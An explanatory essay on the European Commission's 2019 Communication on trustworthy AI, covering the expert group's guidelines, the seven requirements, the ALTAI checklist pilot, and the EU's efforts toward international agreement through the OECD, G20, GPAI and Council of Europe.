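# The European Commission's 2019 Communication "Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence"

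## What the Communication says and what it endorsed

The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), or "the Communication", is a policy paper on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The Commission, the European Union's executive body, adopted it on 8 April 2019 as COM(2019) 168. In it, the Commission backed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, announced a public test of a checklist based on them, and set out a plan to persuade other countries to take the same approach. The Commission uses "human-centric" to describe AI that serves people as a tool and is never an end in itself.

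The requirements and the checklist came from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which a group of outside experts published on the same day as the Communication. The Commission wrote only the Communication, and neither text created any legal duty.

### The 2018 strategy and the expert group

The Communication was the Commission's third on AI within a year. The first, in April 2018, set out a European AI strategy with three aims: to raise the EU's technological and industrial capacity and spread the use of AI across the economy, to prepare for social and economic change, and to secure a suitable ethical and legal framework. The work on ethics belonged to the third aim. In December 2018 the Commission and the member states produced a coordinated plan of about 70 actions, which dealt largely with pooling data and raising money. It aimed for at least €20 billion a year in public and private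 investment over the next decade.

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 outsiders from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group). It asked them to write ethics guidelines for the people who develop and use AI, and to recommend policies and investments to the EU and its governments. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Her account is well informed but protective of the group, which matters where she answers its critics.

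The members had six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it. They published the draft on 18 December 2018 and took comments for six weeks from 511 organisations, companies, research institutes and individuals. The comments clashed on some points. The worst disagreement was over artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task that a human can. Smuha reports that the members themselves argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting.

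The group changed the text in response to other comments. Many readers thought the draft blurred ethics and law, which at worst looked like "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. The group replaced its two-part definition of trustworthy AI with a three-part one: lawful, ethical and robust. Readers also wanted guidance for cases where the requirements conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. They thought the draft's ambition of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" was too narrow, and that the framework should cover any AI application in Europe, wherever its makers are.

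Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, objected to its membership. She told Klöver and Fanta for *No red lines* that the composition was "too industry-dominated" and noted that no academic expert on data protection had a seat. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobby associations, the total was 26, half the group, compared with four specialists in ethics. According to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, another member, this composition affected the document. He and a colleague had drafted a list of non-negotiable "red lines", including citizen scoring and automated identification by facial recognition, but industry members pressed until the term was removed.

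Breton (2022), answering a parliamentary question for the Commission, defended the numbers by saying that the group's two tasks covered much besides ethics and that it needed companies of different types, sizes and sectors. Smuha instead points out that the group adopted its guidelines by consensus, so no bloc could impose its views on the others. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but none did.

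That answers only part of the complaint. A consensus rule stops industry from adding text without the other members' agreement, but it also helps anyone who wants to keep something out, and Metzinger described deletions. Members from outside industry used this power too. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if a section on long-term risks stayed in, and the section shrank to a footnote. This fits Smuha's remark that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most disputed points.

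### Why the Commission adopted a communication

A Commission communication is a policy paper without binding legal force. The Commission uses it to tell the other EU institutions what it thinks and what it intends to do. It addressed this one to the European Parliament, the Council and two advisory committees. Smuha explains that the entire college of commissioners must still agree to adopt a communication. This requires agreement from every commissioner's private office and every department, whether or not the subject concerns them, and can take a long time.

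The Communication appeared on 8 April 2019, only a few weeks after the expert group handed over its final text in March. Besides the unusual speed, the Commission had about 700 active expert groups at the time and rarely devoted a communication to what one of them had written. Smuha attributes the speed to the group's mixed membership, which had already worked through many of the angles that the departments would have raised. If Pachl was right about the membership, though, the group's discussion was lopsided. According to Smuha, the Commission wanted a communication because the guidelines came from independent experts, and without a statement of its own it would have faced repeated questions about whether it stood behind them.

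### The seven requirements

The Ethics Guidelines run from the abstract to the concrete. They start with four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), derive seven requirements from these, and end with an assessment list, a set of questions by which an organisation can check an AI system against the requirements. In the Communication the European Commission did not list the four principles. It went straight to the seven requirements and gave each a paragraph or two. One demand from each shows how specific they are:

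1. Human agency and oversight: public authorities must be able to exercise their oversight powers in line with their mandates.
2. Technical robustness and safety: an AI system must have a fall-back plan in case of problems.
3. Privacy and data governance: organisations must test and document their data sets at every step from planning to deployment, including for systems that they acquire from someone else.
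4. Transparency: users should know that they are dealing with an AI system, and who is responsible for it.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: design should aim at equal access for people with disabilities.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: anyone using AI around elections or political decision-making should give that use careful consideration.
7. Accountability: outside auditors should be able to examine applications that affect fundamental rights.

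An auditor could fairly quickly check whether a fall-back plan exists, but it would be much harder to establish that a campaign had given its software "careful consideration". Other demands are clear enough but very ambitious. Under the privacy requirement, people must have "full control over their own data", and Baker observes in *EU aims to regulate AI ethics* that meaningful control would take more understanding of AI than the average person has. Baker also reports that some privacy activists thought the principles too vague to put into practice.

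The Communication defines human oversight most carefully, describing three forms in a footnote. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the Commission considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. Human-in-command means that people can oversee all of the system's activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it in a given situation, or ensure that someone can override its decisions.

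Suppose a hospital uses software to read scans. With a human in the loop, a radiologist would confirm each reading. With a human on the loop, staff would help design the software and then monitor its error rate, without checking every result. With a human in command, the hospital could choose not to use the software on children's scans, or stop using it altogether.

The Commission added a rule that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. The rule does not prohibit any degree of autonomy, and the Commission did not say how much more testing and control greater autonomy requires. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, already set a firmer limit by giving people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant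 effects.

### What the endorsement covered

The Commission gave its clearest backing to the seven requirements, which it "supports". It "welcomes" the expert group's work on the guidelines as a whole and considers it valuable input for policy-making. It also "encourages" stakeholders to apply the requirements and to test the assessment list, and asks them whether the list needs further adjustment. The pilot phase for testing the list opened in June 2019.

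The Communication omits the expert group's list of critical concerns, which included covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons. It is also milder on trade-offs. The guidelines, as Smuha quotes them, treat certain rights such as human dignity as absolute and say that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". The Communication says only that trade-offs are often unavoidable and that organisations should handle them methodically and account for them.

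The Commission stated that the guidelines "are non-binding" and create no new legal obligations. It added that many existing EU rules on safety, data protection, privacy and the environment already reflect one or more of the requirements. A company would therefore face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines themselves, but could still break the law by doing something they warn against. Pachl considered this "far too little" because she thought the crucial debate was about legislation. According to Baker, BEUC and two other organisations welcomed the guidelines in principle but asked the Commission to map the laws that already apply to AI, find the gaps and update the rules where necessary.

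All seven requirements are meant to apply to every AI system in every sector, but how strictly they apply depends on what the Commission called an "impact-based approach". The Commission's example was that an AI application that suggests an unsuitable book is much less dangerous than one that misdiagnoses a cancer, and could therefore operate under less strict supervision. Strictness depends on the damage an error can do in its setting. The technology hardly matters, since the same technique can pick novels or rank political news before an election. Under accountability, the Commission also wanted impact assessments to be proportionate to the risk.

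The Communication's two examples, book recommendations and cancer diagnosis, are both easy to judge. The Commission offered no scale for cases in between, such as software that sorts job applications, and did not say who decides how serious an impact is. Because the scheme was voluntary, that decision fell to the organisation selling the product. Legally binding risk categories came only later, with the EU's AI Act.

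### Ethics as a competitive advantage

The Commission also expected European companies to profit from this approach. It reasoned that if developers applied AI without reflection, some of the results would be bad and citizens would be reluctant to use it. Respect for fundamental values would make the public more willing to accept the technology. The Commission thought European companies could extend their existing reputation for safe, high-quality products into a brand of trustworthy AI that sells. Andrus Ansip, the Commission's vice-president for digital matters, called ethical AI "a win-win proposition".

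Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation disagreed. *Europe Thinks Ethics Is the Key to Winning the A.I. Race* (Meyer, 2019) describes the center as an affiliate of a prominent US tech-industry lobbying group. Chivot liked the plan to test the guidelines before making rules, but she called competing on ethics rather than on value and accuracy "a losing strategy" and warned that pessimism about AI would increase opposition to it. In remarks that Baker also reports, she said that the guidelines wrongly treat AI as inherently untrustworthy, and that no evidence supports the claim that the public will trust AI only if it is explicable.

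She had a point, since nearly all of the Communication's 24 footnotes cite laws, official documents and EU projects, and none cites research on what makes people accept or buy AI products. Her contrast between ethics and accuracy is weaker, because the requirement of technical robustness and safety includes accuracy. Some companies did share the Commission's hopes. Vodafone's privacy officer told Baker that the draft guidelines matched the company's own approach of using trustworthy technology "as a competitive advantage". But that is one firm's statement about itself, and Meyer pointed to larger forces, such as the enormous amounts of user data that American companies collect and China's weaker privacy protections.

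A further difficulty, which Chivot did not raise, is that a brand helps its owner only if it sets the owner apart. The Commission wanted all suppliers of AI in the EU's internal market, including foreign firms, to apply the guidelines, and it hoped to persuade other countries to adopt similar ones. The more it succeeded, the less the guidelines would distinguish European firms, though those firms might still gain from a head start. The Commission also wrote that respect for fundamental rights is "essential in itself", so the case for the requirements does not depend on whether they give firms a commercial advantage.

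### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Chivot and the Commission disagreed about how to win the public's trust in AI. Smuha notes in a footnote that some critics of the guidelines objected to the word "trust" itself, because trust belongs to relations between people and it makes no sense to speak of trusting a machine. The objection rests on a distinction philosophers often draw between trusting and relying. A driver relies on a car's brakes. If they fail, the brakes have not betrayed the driver, but a mechanic who passed them without looking has. On this view, an AI system can be reliable or unreliable, as brakes can, but the word "trustworthy" applies only to people.

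The expert group replied to its critics with a new paragraph in the final guidelines. It wrote that trust depends on "the system in its overall context", including all the people and processes involved over the system's life. This answer is reasonable but limited, because the same paragraph also mentions the trustworthiness of "the AI system itself". The group therefore kept the claim its critics had attacked, that an AI system can itself be trustworthy. The Commission did not take up the question in the Communication. It wrote that developers should put people at the centre so that the technology is "worthy of the public's trust".

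Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, writes that the guidelines rest on a "non-trivial assumption" that people can trust AI systems themselves. He shares the assumption and tries to justify it with the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust. On Hawley's account, to trust someone is to believe that they are committed to a certain action and to rely on them to do it. The commitments need not be moral, which makes the idea easier to apply to machines. In Ferrario's version, an AI system has a profile of commitments that depends on its intended use, for example to accuracy, safeguards against bias and explainability. Documents set out how far the system will meet each commitment, and the system deserves trust to the extent that it meets them as documented.

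This gives "trustworthy AI" a definite and checkable meaning, but it is less clear that it defeats the objection. The trust seems to be placed in the company after all, since the company writes the documents and has to answer for them, while a diagnostic program makes no commitments. That is close to where the expert group's reply had put much of the trust.

Two other papers criticize the concept itself. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) notes that the only clear definition of trust in the guidelines comes from a brief reference to one earlier work, with no analysis of it.

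*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) draws on African relational ethics and treats trust as a relationship in which the trusted party has a duty to meet expectations and the trusting party has a duty to accept being vulnerable. It also raises a complaint common among philosophers, that current frameworks fail to distinguish trust from trustworthiness.

The Communication can be criticized for confusing trustworthiness with trust, and the confusion affects its argument. The seven requirements concern trustworthiness, meaning qualities that a developer can build into a system and an auditor can check for. But the commercial advantage the Commission hoped for depends on public trust. People may avoid a system that meets all seven requirements or use one that meets none, and the Commission gave no evidence that meeting the requirements would change their minds.

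## The pilot phase and the revised checklist

When the Commission endorsed the seven requirements in April 2019, their accompanying assessment list was still untested. Smuha recalls that the expert group had planned to try the list on a few real uses of AI before releasing its final text, but the nine-month deadline made that impossible. The list had received much less scrutiny than the principles and requirements, which the public had discussed at length, and the group was sceptical about publishing it on time.

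The members proposed a public trial, and the Commission agreed. The group could then publish the list on schedule as a pilot version and take until 2020 to write a better one. The group also wanted a trial because its members did not think every organisation could put the requirements into practice in the same way, though they agreed that the same requirements should apply to all AI systems. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018 had already set out a plan to adapt the list to specific use cases, and the group needed to hear from people in different industries to do that.

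### The Commission's plan

In the Communication, the European Commission divided the work into a trial and outreach. From June 2019 anyone could test the assessment list and suggest improvements, and the expert group would hold a more detailed review with public and private organisations. For the outreach, members of the group would present the guidelines to industry and other interested parties in the member states, who would get another chance to comment.

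The Commission also wanted to apply the guidelines in projects it already supported. It mentioned a shared database of medical images for training software to recognise common cancers, and cross-border routes for testing automated vehicles. The results would contribute to the evaluation of the pilot.

The Commission promised that all feedback would be evaluated by the end of 2019, only about a month after the survey closed on 1 December. At the beginning of 2020 the expert group would "review and update the guidelines", and the Commission would then propose any next steps.

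### How the trial worked

The pilot phase opened on 26 June 2019 at the first assembly of the European AI Alliance, the Commission's open forum for discussing AI. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes three ways to take part: an online survey for registered participants, in-depth interviews, and examples of good practice that anyone could share through the Alliance.

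The survey had separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical respondents, according to DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. (Gry Hasselbalch, a co-founder of DataEthics.eu, was a member of the expert group.) Separate questionnaires were sensible because an engineer can judge a question about accuracy testing, while a manager may know better who would handle a complaint. The group also held fifty interviews with organisations it chose from those that volunteered. The Commission had announced interviews in both the public and private sectors, but DataEthics.eu describes the interviewees as companies, so it is unclear how many public authorities the group interviewed.

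Sources give three different figures for participation. AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019), which reproduces the Commission's announcement, reports that over 300 organisations had expressed interest by the launch. *Is your AI trustworthy?*, a page by the law firm Reed Smith, reported over 450 registered stakeholders with a few days left. The Commission's final count was over 350 stakeholders who took part. The figures are rounded and may not cover the same channels, but they suggest that roughly a fifth of those who registered never contributed.

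The participants had also selected themselves. Such a sample is good for finding faults, because if one firm shows that a question makes no sense for its product, the fault is real, however unusual the firm. But the sample cannot show how common a fault is, since organisations that already care about AI ethics, or that employ someone to answer Commission surveys, are more likely to sign up. It also reveals very little about companies that would never open the list, which are the ones a voluntary scheme most needs to reach.

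The Commission wanted to test the guidelines' "workability and feasibility", meaning whether organisations could use the list. The pilot could not show whether systems became safer or fairer as a result. Smuha compared the exercise to a "policy sandbox", a space for trying out rules before fixing them, and thought the data could help Europe regulate more intelligently than its rivals. The comparison is a little generous, since the Commission mostly learned what participants chose to report. Smuha also left open whether the Commission would make proper use of the results.

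The Commission and the expert group summarised those results only briefly on their pages about the pilot. The Commission wrote that the feedback had helped it understand how an organisation can implement the list and where the list still needed tailoring. The group wrote that the list needed work on its feasibility, its questions, its organisation, and its relation to existing rules and good practice. Neither summary breaks the participants down by size, sector or country, or gives the number of complaints about each question. Without these figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the group followed most of the participants or picked among their requests.

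### What the participants asked for

Some of the written submissions are public and much more specific. Allied for Startups, which represents startup associations, consulted 46 of its members and argued that the list should make trustworthy AI cheaper to build, and that startups would use it widely only if it reduced their costs. In many startups the founder is also the compliance officer, the director of operations and the HR manager, and may not be an expert in any of these jobs.

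Allied for Startups said in its submission that four questions needed more explanation. They concerned risks to the environment or animals, fundamental rights, trade-offs between interests and values, and whether an AI system makes clear that its social interaction is simulated. Allied for Startups also wanted the group to drop questions on good product design that other laws already covered, and to focus on problems specific to AI, such as biased data and explainability. It suggested arranging the questions by stage of product development and making the answers lead to practical recommendations.

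These requests are reasonable for a team of three or four people, but they partly conflict. Allied for Startups wanted questions that were as specific as possible, yet technology-neutral and open to products nobody had thought of yet. It admitted that specific questions are harder to write because startups' products are novel.

Other commenters asked the group for additions. In its *AI assessment list comments*, CRIDES, a Belgian law research centre, criticised the guidelines for paying too little attention to children and other vulnerable groups. It also thought the list should help organisations recognise, before deployment, when it is best not to use AI at all. In *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (2019), the think tank cep found the list useful but asked for concrete examples. It would have been difficult to add examples and questions about vulnerable people while also shortening the list.

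The most systematic outside review came from a task force at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. In *Task Force Evaluation of the HLEG Trustworthy AI Assessment List (Pilot Version)*, Pupillo, Ferreira and Fantin (2020) checked whether each of the list's 131 items referred to existing law or only to moral principles, and whether it suited different levels of risk. They also looked at how easily developers and small companies could measure and implement each item, and whether it would create obstacles for industry. Because the task force worked on cybersecurity, they also checked whether the items reflected the fundamental differences between attacks on AI and traditional cyberattacks. For example, an attacker may tamper with the data a system learns from without breaking into the system itself.

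The task force suggested changes to the items, including additions to strengthen the protection of human rights, according to Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation that contributed to the review. The task force presented its work to Commission officials on 22 January 2020, seven weeks after the survey closed, while the group was still revising the list. Homo Digitalis reports that the response was extremely positive, though it was describing its own work. Pupillo and his co-authors considered the public exercise a success because more than 450 stakeholders had signed up and were contributing, but the Commission's final count was lower.

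### What changed in ALTAI

The High-Level Expert Group on AI presented the revised list, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), on 17 July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool. According to the tool's website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group shortened the list, removed overlaps, made the wording consistent and cut adjectives that readers could interpret in different ways. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations, so that a company could see which questions concerned duties it already had.

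In the web tool, the user's answers determine which questions appear next. For example, a company whose software only schedules wind turbine repairs should not have to work through questions about customers who mistake a chatbot for a person. At the end, the tool shows how well the system meets each of the seven requirements, based on the user's own assessment, and gives recommendations.

Allied for Startups therefore got several of its requests, including a shorter list and practical recommendations. But the expert group still organised the list by the seven requirements, not by the stages of product development. It also kept questions about matters that other laws cover. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI*, a law firm's summary, includes one on measures to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation. At least one adjective open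 to interpretation also remained, in a question about whether the organisation has a "proper procedure" for results in which the system has low confidence.

The question about fundamental rights shows what the revision could and could not fix. In the 2019 list, the group asked whether an organisation had carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment if its system might harm those rights. Allied for Startups wrote only that this question needed more explanation and context.

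Suppose a three-person startup sells software that sorts job applications. The founders would have to know which rights are fundamental, what an assessment involves, and whether their software could harm any of these rights. The assessment is supposed to answer that last question, so they would have to do part of the assessment to find out whether they needed one.

In ALTAI the group moved the assessment ahead of the list, and organisations should now carry it out whether or not they suspect a problem. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Fundamental Rights* page suggests questions about discrimination, children's rights, privacy, and freedom of expression and assembly. The founders would have to consider whether their software might discriminate on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability or age, and say whether they have processes to test for and correct bias during development, deployment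 and use. They could start by comparing how often the software rejects men and women with similar qualifications.

This is much clearer, and the questions about harm to children partly address CRIDES's complaint. It also requires more work, because the assessment now comes before every use of the list and the privacy questions may lead to a separate data protection assessment. Some questions still require legal judgement, such as whether a system respects freedom of expression. The suggested questions are only examples, so a company selling software to courts would have to write its own questions about the right to a fair trial.

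The vagueness of the 2019 question became more important when Article 27 of the EU AI Act made fundamental rights impact assessments compulsory for public bodies and certain private companies that deploy high-risk AI systems. More than five years after ALTAI, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency still saw a need for guidance to help providers and deployers use these assessments (*Assessing high-risk AI*, 2025).

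Two of the other questions that Allied for Startups had singled out also became easier to answer. Inside Privacy's summary has a question about ways of measuring environmental impact, such as energy use and carbon emissions, instead of a general one about risks to the environment or animals. The 2019 question about simulated social interaction required a system to signal that it has no capacity for "understanding" or "feeling". The summary instead has a question about whether users could be confused about whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. A company can test that by asking its users, without taking a position on whether machines can understand or feel.

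### The promised update of the guidelines

The Communication had promised that the expert group would review and update the guidelines themselves, not just the checklist. The Commission's press release, as reprinted in Digitalisation World's *Artificial intelligence*, was narrower, saying that the group would review "the assessment lists for the key requirements".

In line with the press release, the group replaced the list, which had been the third chapter of the guidelines, and left the more abstract chapters unchanged. When it presented ALTAI, it still referred readers to the April 2019 guidelines, with the same four principles and seven requirements. The revision came a few months later than the Commission had planned. The group's term had ended in June 2020, so it had no obvious occasion to return to the rest of the text.

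It is hard to say whether this was a loss. The pilot focused on the list, and complaints about confusing questions are no reason to rewrite a principle such as the prevention of harm. But CRIDES's complaint about vulnerable groups concerned the guidelines as well as the list, and the Commission had invited comments on both.

The group had also hoped for a more tailored list, but ALTAI is a single general list for all sectors. Organisations can pick the elements that suit their system and add others, which leaves most of the tailoring to them. This is flexible, but a startup without a lawyer or an ethicist may not know what to add.

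### ALTAI in use

Later users complained that ALTAI was too general. *ETAPAS and ALTAI*, a policy brief from an EU-funded project led by Italy's Ministry of Economy and Finance, reviews 26 papers on uses of ALTAI in fields such as health, education and transport, and includes feedback from other EU projects that had tried the tool. The brief should be read with some care, because ETAPAS was developing its own assessment method and the brief's comparison of the two mostly favours ETAPAS. It cites no literature from after 2022.

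The projects liked having a common framework, which made it easier to compare results and share what they had learned. They also thought the expert group's name and the Commission's support made the process credible. Several papers on education found that developers could build the requirements into a system from the design stage, for example in software that warns universities when students are in difficulty. But papers on education and on health criticised the lack of advice specific to their field, and the health papers added that ALTAI does not explain its recommendations.

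The projects also found the instructions complicated and the questionnaire slow to complete. Many questions looked simple, but answering them properly took tools and expertise that small companies might not have. Allied for Startups had given a similar warning in 2019. The complaint about time is not entirely consistent with the brief's statement elsewhere that ALTAI took less time than ETAPAS's own method, though both may be true, since the ETAPAS method also took its users a long time.

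On security, the brief reports a complaint that the pilot version of the list overlooked adversarial attacks, in which someone feeds a system inputs designed to make it fail. The brief does not say whether ALTAI fixed the problem. The CEPS task force later argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021) that standards should aim for reliable AI rather than trustworthy AI, because it is hard to know whether a system that learns will keep behaving as expected. The task force suggested running a copy of the system alongside the original and checking whether the two begin to differ. A questionnaire cannot detect such a change between assessments, and ALTAI users have to start a new form each time.

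The most serious reported problem was whether respondents answered honestly. The EU projects reported that the questionnaire made most respondents defensive and that respondents skipped many questions. They concluded that self-assessment was not enough and that outside reviewers should check the results. Some legal scholars went further and warned that an organisation could manipulate its answers to improve its reputation.

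ALTAI had no mechanism to prevent this. It also did little for companies that answered honestly. Inside Privacy noted at the launch that there was no certification scheme to show that a company followed the list. The Commission had hoped that trustworthy AI would become a European brand, but customers could not tell a company that had worked carefully through ALTAI from one that had skipped half the questions.

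## The plan for an international consensus

The Commission hoped that other countries would also use something like the assessment list. It wrote that the EU could take the lead in developing international guidelines on AI "and, if possible, a related assessment mechanism". The Commission reasoned that Europe could not settle the ethics of AI alone because data, algorithms and research money cross borders. The member states had already supported taking the EU's ethical approach abroad, in conclusions the Council adopted in February 2019.

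### What the Commission promised

The Commission planned to start with like-minded governments that had their own draft ethics guidelines, such as Japan, Canada and Singapore. It would explore how far these drafts and the EU's guidelines could converge, then work with these governments to prepare a broader discussion. It would also look into how companies and international organisations from outside the EU could help test the assessment list.

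The Commission would also contribute to the G7 and G20, hold bilateral and multilateral meetings, take part in the work of international standards bodies, and share information about public policies with international organisations.

Most of these promises would have been hard to break because the Commission set no dates and no target for the number of countries. It could also have kept its promise to explore convergence with Japan without finding any. It is unclear how many outsiders joined the pilot.

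Smuha notes that the Commission wanted international agreement but had made clear that talks with other countries should not weaken fundamental rights or the EU's other core values. Other countries would therefore have to do most of the moving for positions to converge.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was the model for the plan. Baker describes the Ethics Guidelines as part of a plan to export European norms and values, as the EU had done with data protection. According to Smuha, by 2019 the Commission had recognised the data protection rules of 13 countries and territories as adequate, including those of Japan, Argentina and New Zealand. These governments had a practical reason to follow the EU, since recognition lets personal data flow freely from the EU to their companies, but a government that copied the guidelines would have gained no comparable benefit.

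### The alliance project

The plan includes one funded project, "An international alliance for a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence", which is described in a footnote to the Communication. The Commission would pay for it from the Partnership Instrument, an EU fund for cooperation with non-EU countries. The EU and like-minded countries would use the project to discuss how to apply the expert group's guidelines and to reach a common approach. The project would also monitor the uptake of AI worldwide and hold public events alongside international meetings.

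In its 2021 review of the coordinated plan on AI, the European Commission reported launching "a large foreign policy instrument project" in September 2020, but did not give its budget. The contractor, GFA Consulting Group, lists the contract's value as €2,497,100 for 2020 to 2024 on its page *International alliance for a human-centric approach to Artificial Intelligence*. That is roughly €600,000 a year, enough for a small team and some events, though the Commission may have had costs outside this contract.

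GFA Consulting Group also says the aim was to "prepare the ground for building a global alliance", which is more modest than the title suggests. The list of first partners for policy dialogues included Japan, Canada and Australia, with South Korea as a possible addition, but not Singapore.

The project was called InTouchAI.eu. *From Slovenia to EXPO Dubai*, a European Commission blog post by the project's team leader, dates the official launch to a conference in Slovenia in September 2021, a year later than the start date the Commission had reported. The next big event was at the world's fair in Dubai in March 2022 and included a forum on the EU's vision, workshops on health and sustainability, and an exhibition.

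In November 2022 the team went to the Paris Peace Forum and then to COP27, the UN climate conference in Egypt. The European Commission's *European Human-Centric Approaches to AI & Collaborations Shown at PPF & COP27* claims an audience of thousands, on site or online. The end of the page lists only about 1,300 and 836 views for two recorded sessions in Paris, 90 for one at COP27, and "50+" followed by two question marks for another at COP27.

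The team also supported Commission officials in policy dialogues with the United States, India and Japan. This work may have mattered more than the events, but much less of it is publicly documented. A year later the consulting firm PwC, a partner in the project, helped organise an assembly of the European AI Alliance in Madrid, according to PwC's *Support for International outreach for human-centric artificial intelligence initiative*.

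These efforts do not appear to have produced an alliance of states. PwC's name for the project, "international outreach", describes it better than "alliance".

The project did produce research, including a study of what "human-centric" means. Carolina Aguerre and Gry Hasselbalch based DataEthics.eu's *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI* on that work. At least five years after the Communication, they found that many AI frameworks around the world named the human-centric approach as their foundation, but that nobody had properly defined it.

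They say that "human-centric AI" has several meanings. In law, it refers to the EU's AI regulation, and in ethics, to trustworthy AI and the seven requirements. It also refers to the aim of developing AI that benefits humanity as a whole and not just a few. A government can endorse this aim without accepting the other meanings, so the spread of the phrase is weak evidence that countries agree.

### The OECD and G20 principles

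Countries reached a wider agreement before the alliance project began. In May 2019, a month after the Communication, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, published its own principles for AI. Its 36 members adopted them, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. More than half of these 42 countries belonged to the EU at the time.

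The OECD has five principles: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Each has a close counterpart among the seven requirements. The OECD dealt with the other two requirements, human oversight and privacy, mainly under human-centred values. It also made recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change, which the EU had covered in its 2018 strategy.

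The larger difference is that the Ethics Guidelines are more detailed. Smuha calls the OECD principles "relatively abstract" and points out that they do not explain how to follow them in practice. Under the OECD principles, for example, a company that sells software for reading hospital scans should be accountable for the software's proper functioning. Under the Ethics Guidelines, auditors should also be able to examine the software, and the company has a list of questions to work through, which the OECD principles did not provide.

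In June 2019 the G20's trade and digital ministers, meeting under Japan's chairmanship, backed principles drawn from the OECD's. This brought in countries that had taken no part in the OECD's work, including China and Russia, and Smuha rightly sees it as a sign of support beyond the West. But the text was non-binding, and the ministers only "took note" of the OECD's recommendations to governments. China and the EU, for example, have very different ideas about how the state may use facial recognition, and both could support a principle of fairness without changing anything.

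### Whether the EU led

There is some evidence that the OECD followed the EU. The expert group published its draft in December 2018, five months before the OECD principles came out, and Smuha reports that the OECD chose to use the group's concept of "trustworthy AI".

However, several members of the EU's expert group also sat on the OECD's, and the Commission itself was a member of the OECD group. Ideas could have passed between the groups in either direction, so the publication dates of the two texts do not show where each idea started. Finding out would require comparing successive drafts from both groups.

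The overlap also weakens Smuha's claim that the spread of the group's concepts "confirms the soundness" of its framework. Agreement between groups that shared members is a much weaker reason for confidence in their principles than agreement between separate groups would have been.

The G20 ministers committed themselves to a "human-centered" approach to AI at their meeting in Japan in June 2019. They may have owed the phrase to Japan as much as to the Commission. The Commission acknowledged in the Communication that international discussion of AI ethics had intensified after Japan put the topic high on the G7's agenda in 2016, and the Japanese government published its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in March 2019, shortly before the Communication appeared.

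### Human rights as common ground

Katherine O'Keefe, head of research and training at the Irish firm Castlebridge, doubted that the guidelines suited the whole world. She told Baker that they were "wholly focused on the European human rights perspective". She wanted guidelines for global use to also draw on other traditions, such as Asian philosophies and indigenous ethics, many of which put more weight on relationships.

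The difference can matter in practice. Suppose a family installs a system that watches over an elderly father at home. He has consented, his data are secure, and a person can override the system at any time. An assessment based on individual rights might find little wrong. Someone who starts from relationships would also ask whether his children now visit less often. The Communication gives this kind of effect one sentence in its seven requirements, warning that AI can damage people's social skills.

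Smuha gives the main argument on the other side, that the expert group made its framework easier to accept outside Europe by basing it on human rights. People looking for universal moral rules often turn to human rights as one of the most workable candidates, because countries in many regions have recognised them in international agreements. Smuha concedes that countries do not enforce these rights universally or equally.

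This is a good account of what governments will sign, but it does not answer O'Keefe's complaint that the guidelines leave out some things that matter. The two positions are compatible, since a framework could start from human rights and add questions about relationships.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has since asked governments to accept binding rules on this basis. Its members' foreign ministers agreed in May 2019 to examine a legal framework for AI, and in September 2024 the organisation opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature. The Commission negotiated for the EU and signed on the first day, as did the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel. Japan and Canada signed in February 2025.

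The convention goes further than anything in the Communication's plan because it binds the states that ratify it, though not those that have only signed. The negotiators left each state considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies and exempted national security. The Council of Europe may add to the convention. Its *Call for tender*, which closed in May 2026, sought consultants to study possible further legal instruments on AI in policing, justice and border control.

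### The Global Partnership on AI

The EU was also a founding member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which brings together governments and outside experts. It began in 2020 with 15 members and merged with the OECD's work on AI in July 2024. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* now lists 46 countries and the EU as members. The partnership's council met in New Delhi in February 2026.

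This is the closest thing to the broad group of like-minded countries that the Commission wanted, though the EU built it together with others. Half of the 46 countries are EU members, and China and Russia are absent. To join, a country must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI and show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, but it does not have to accept the EU's guidelines.

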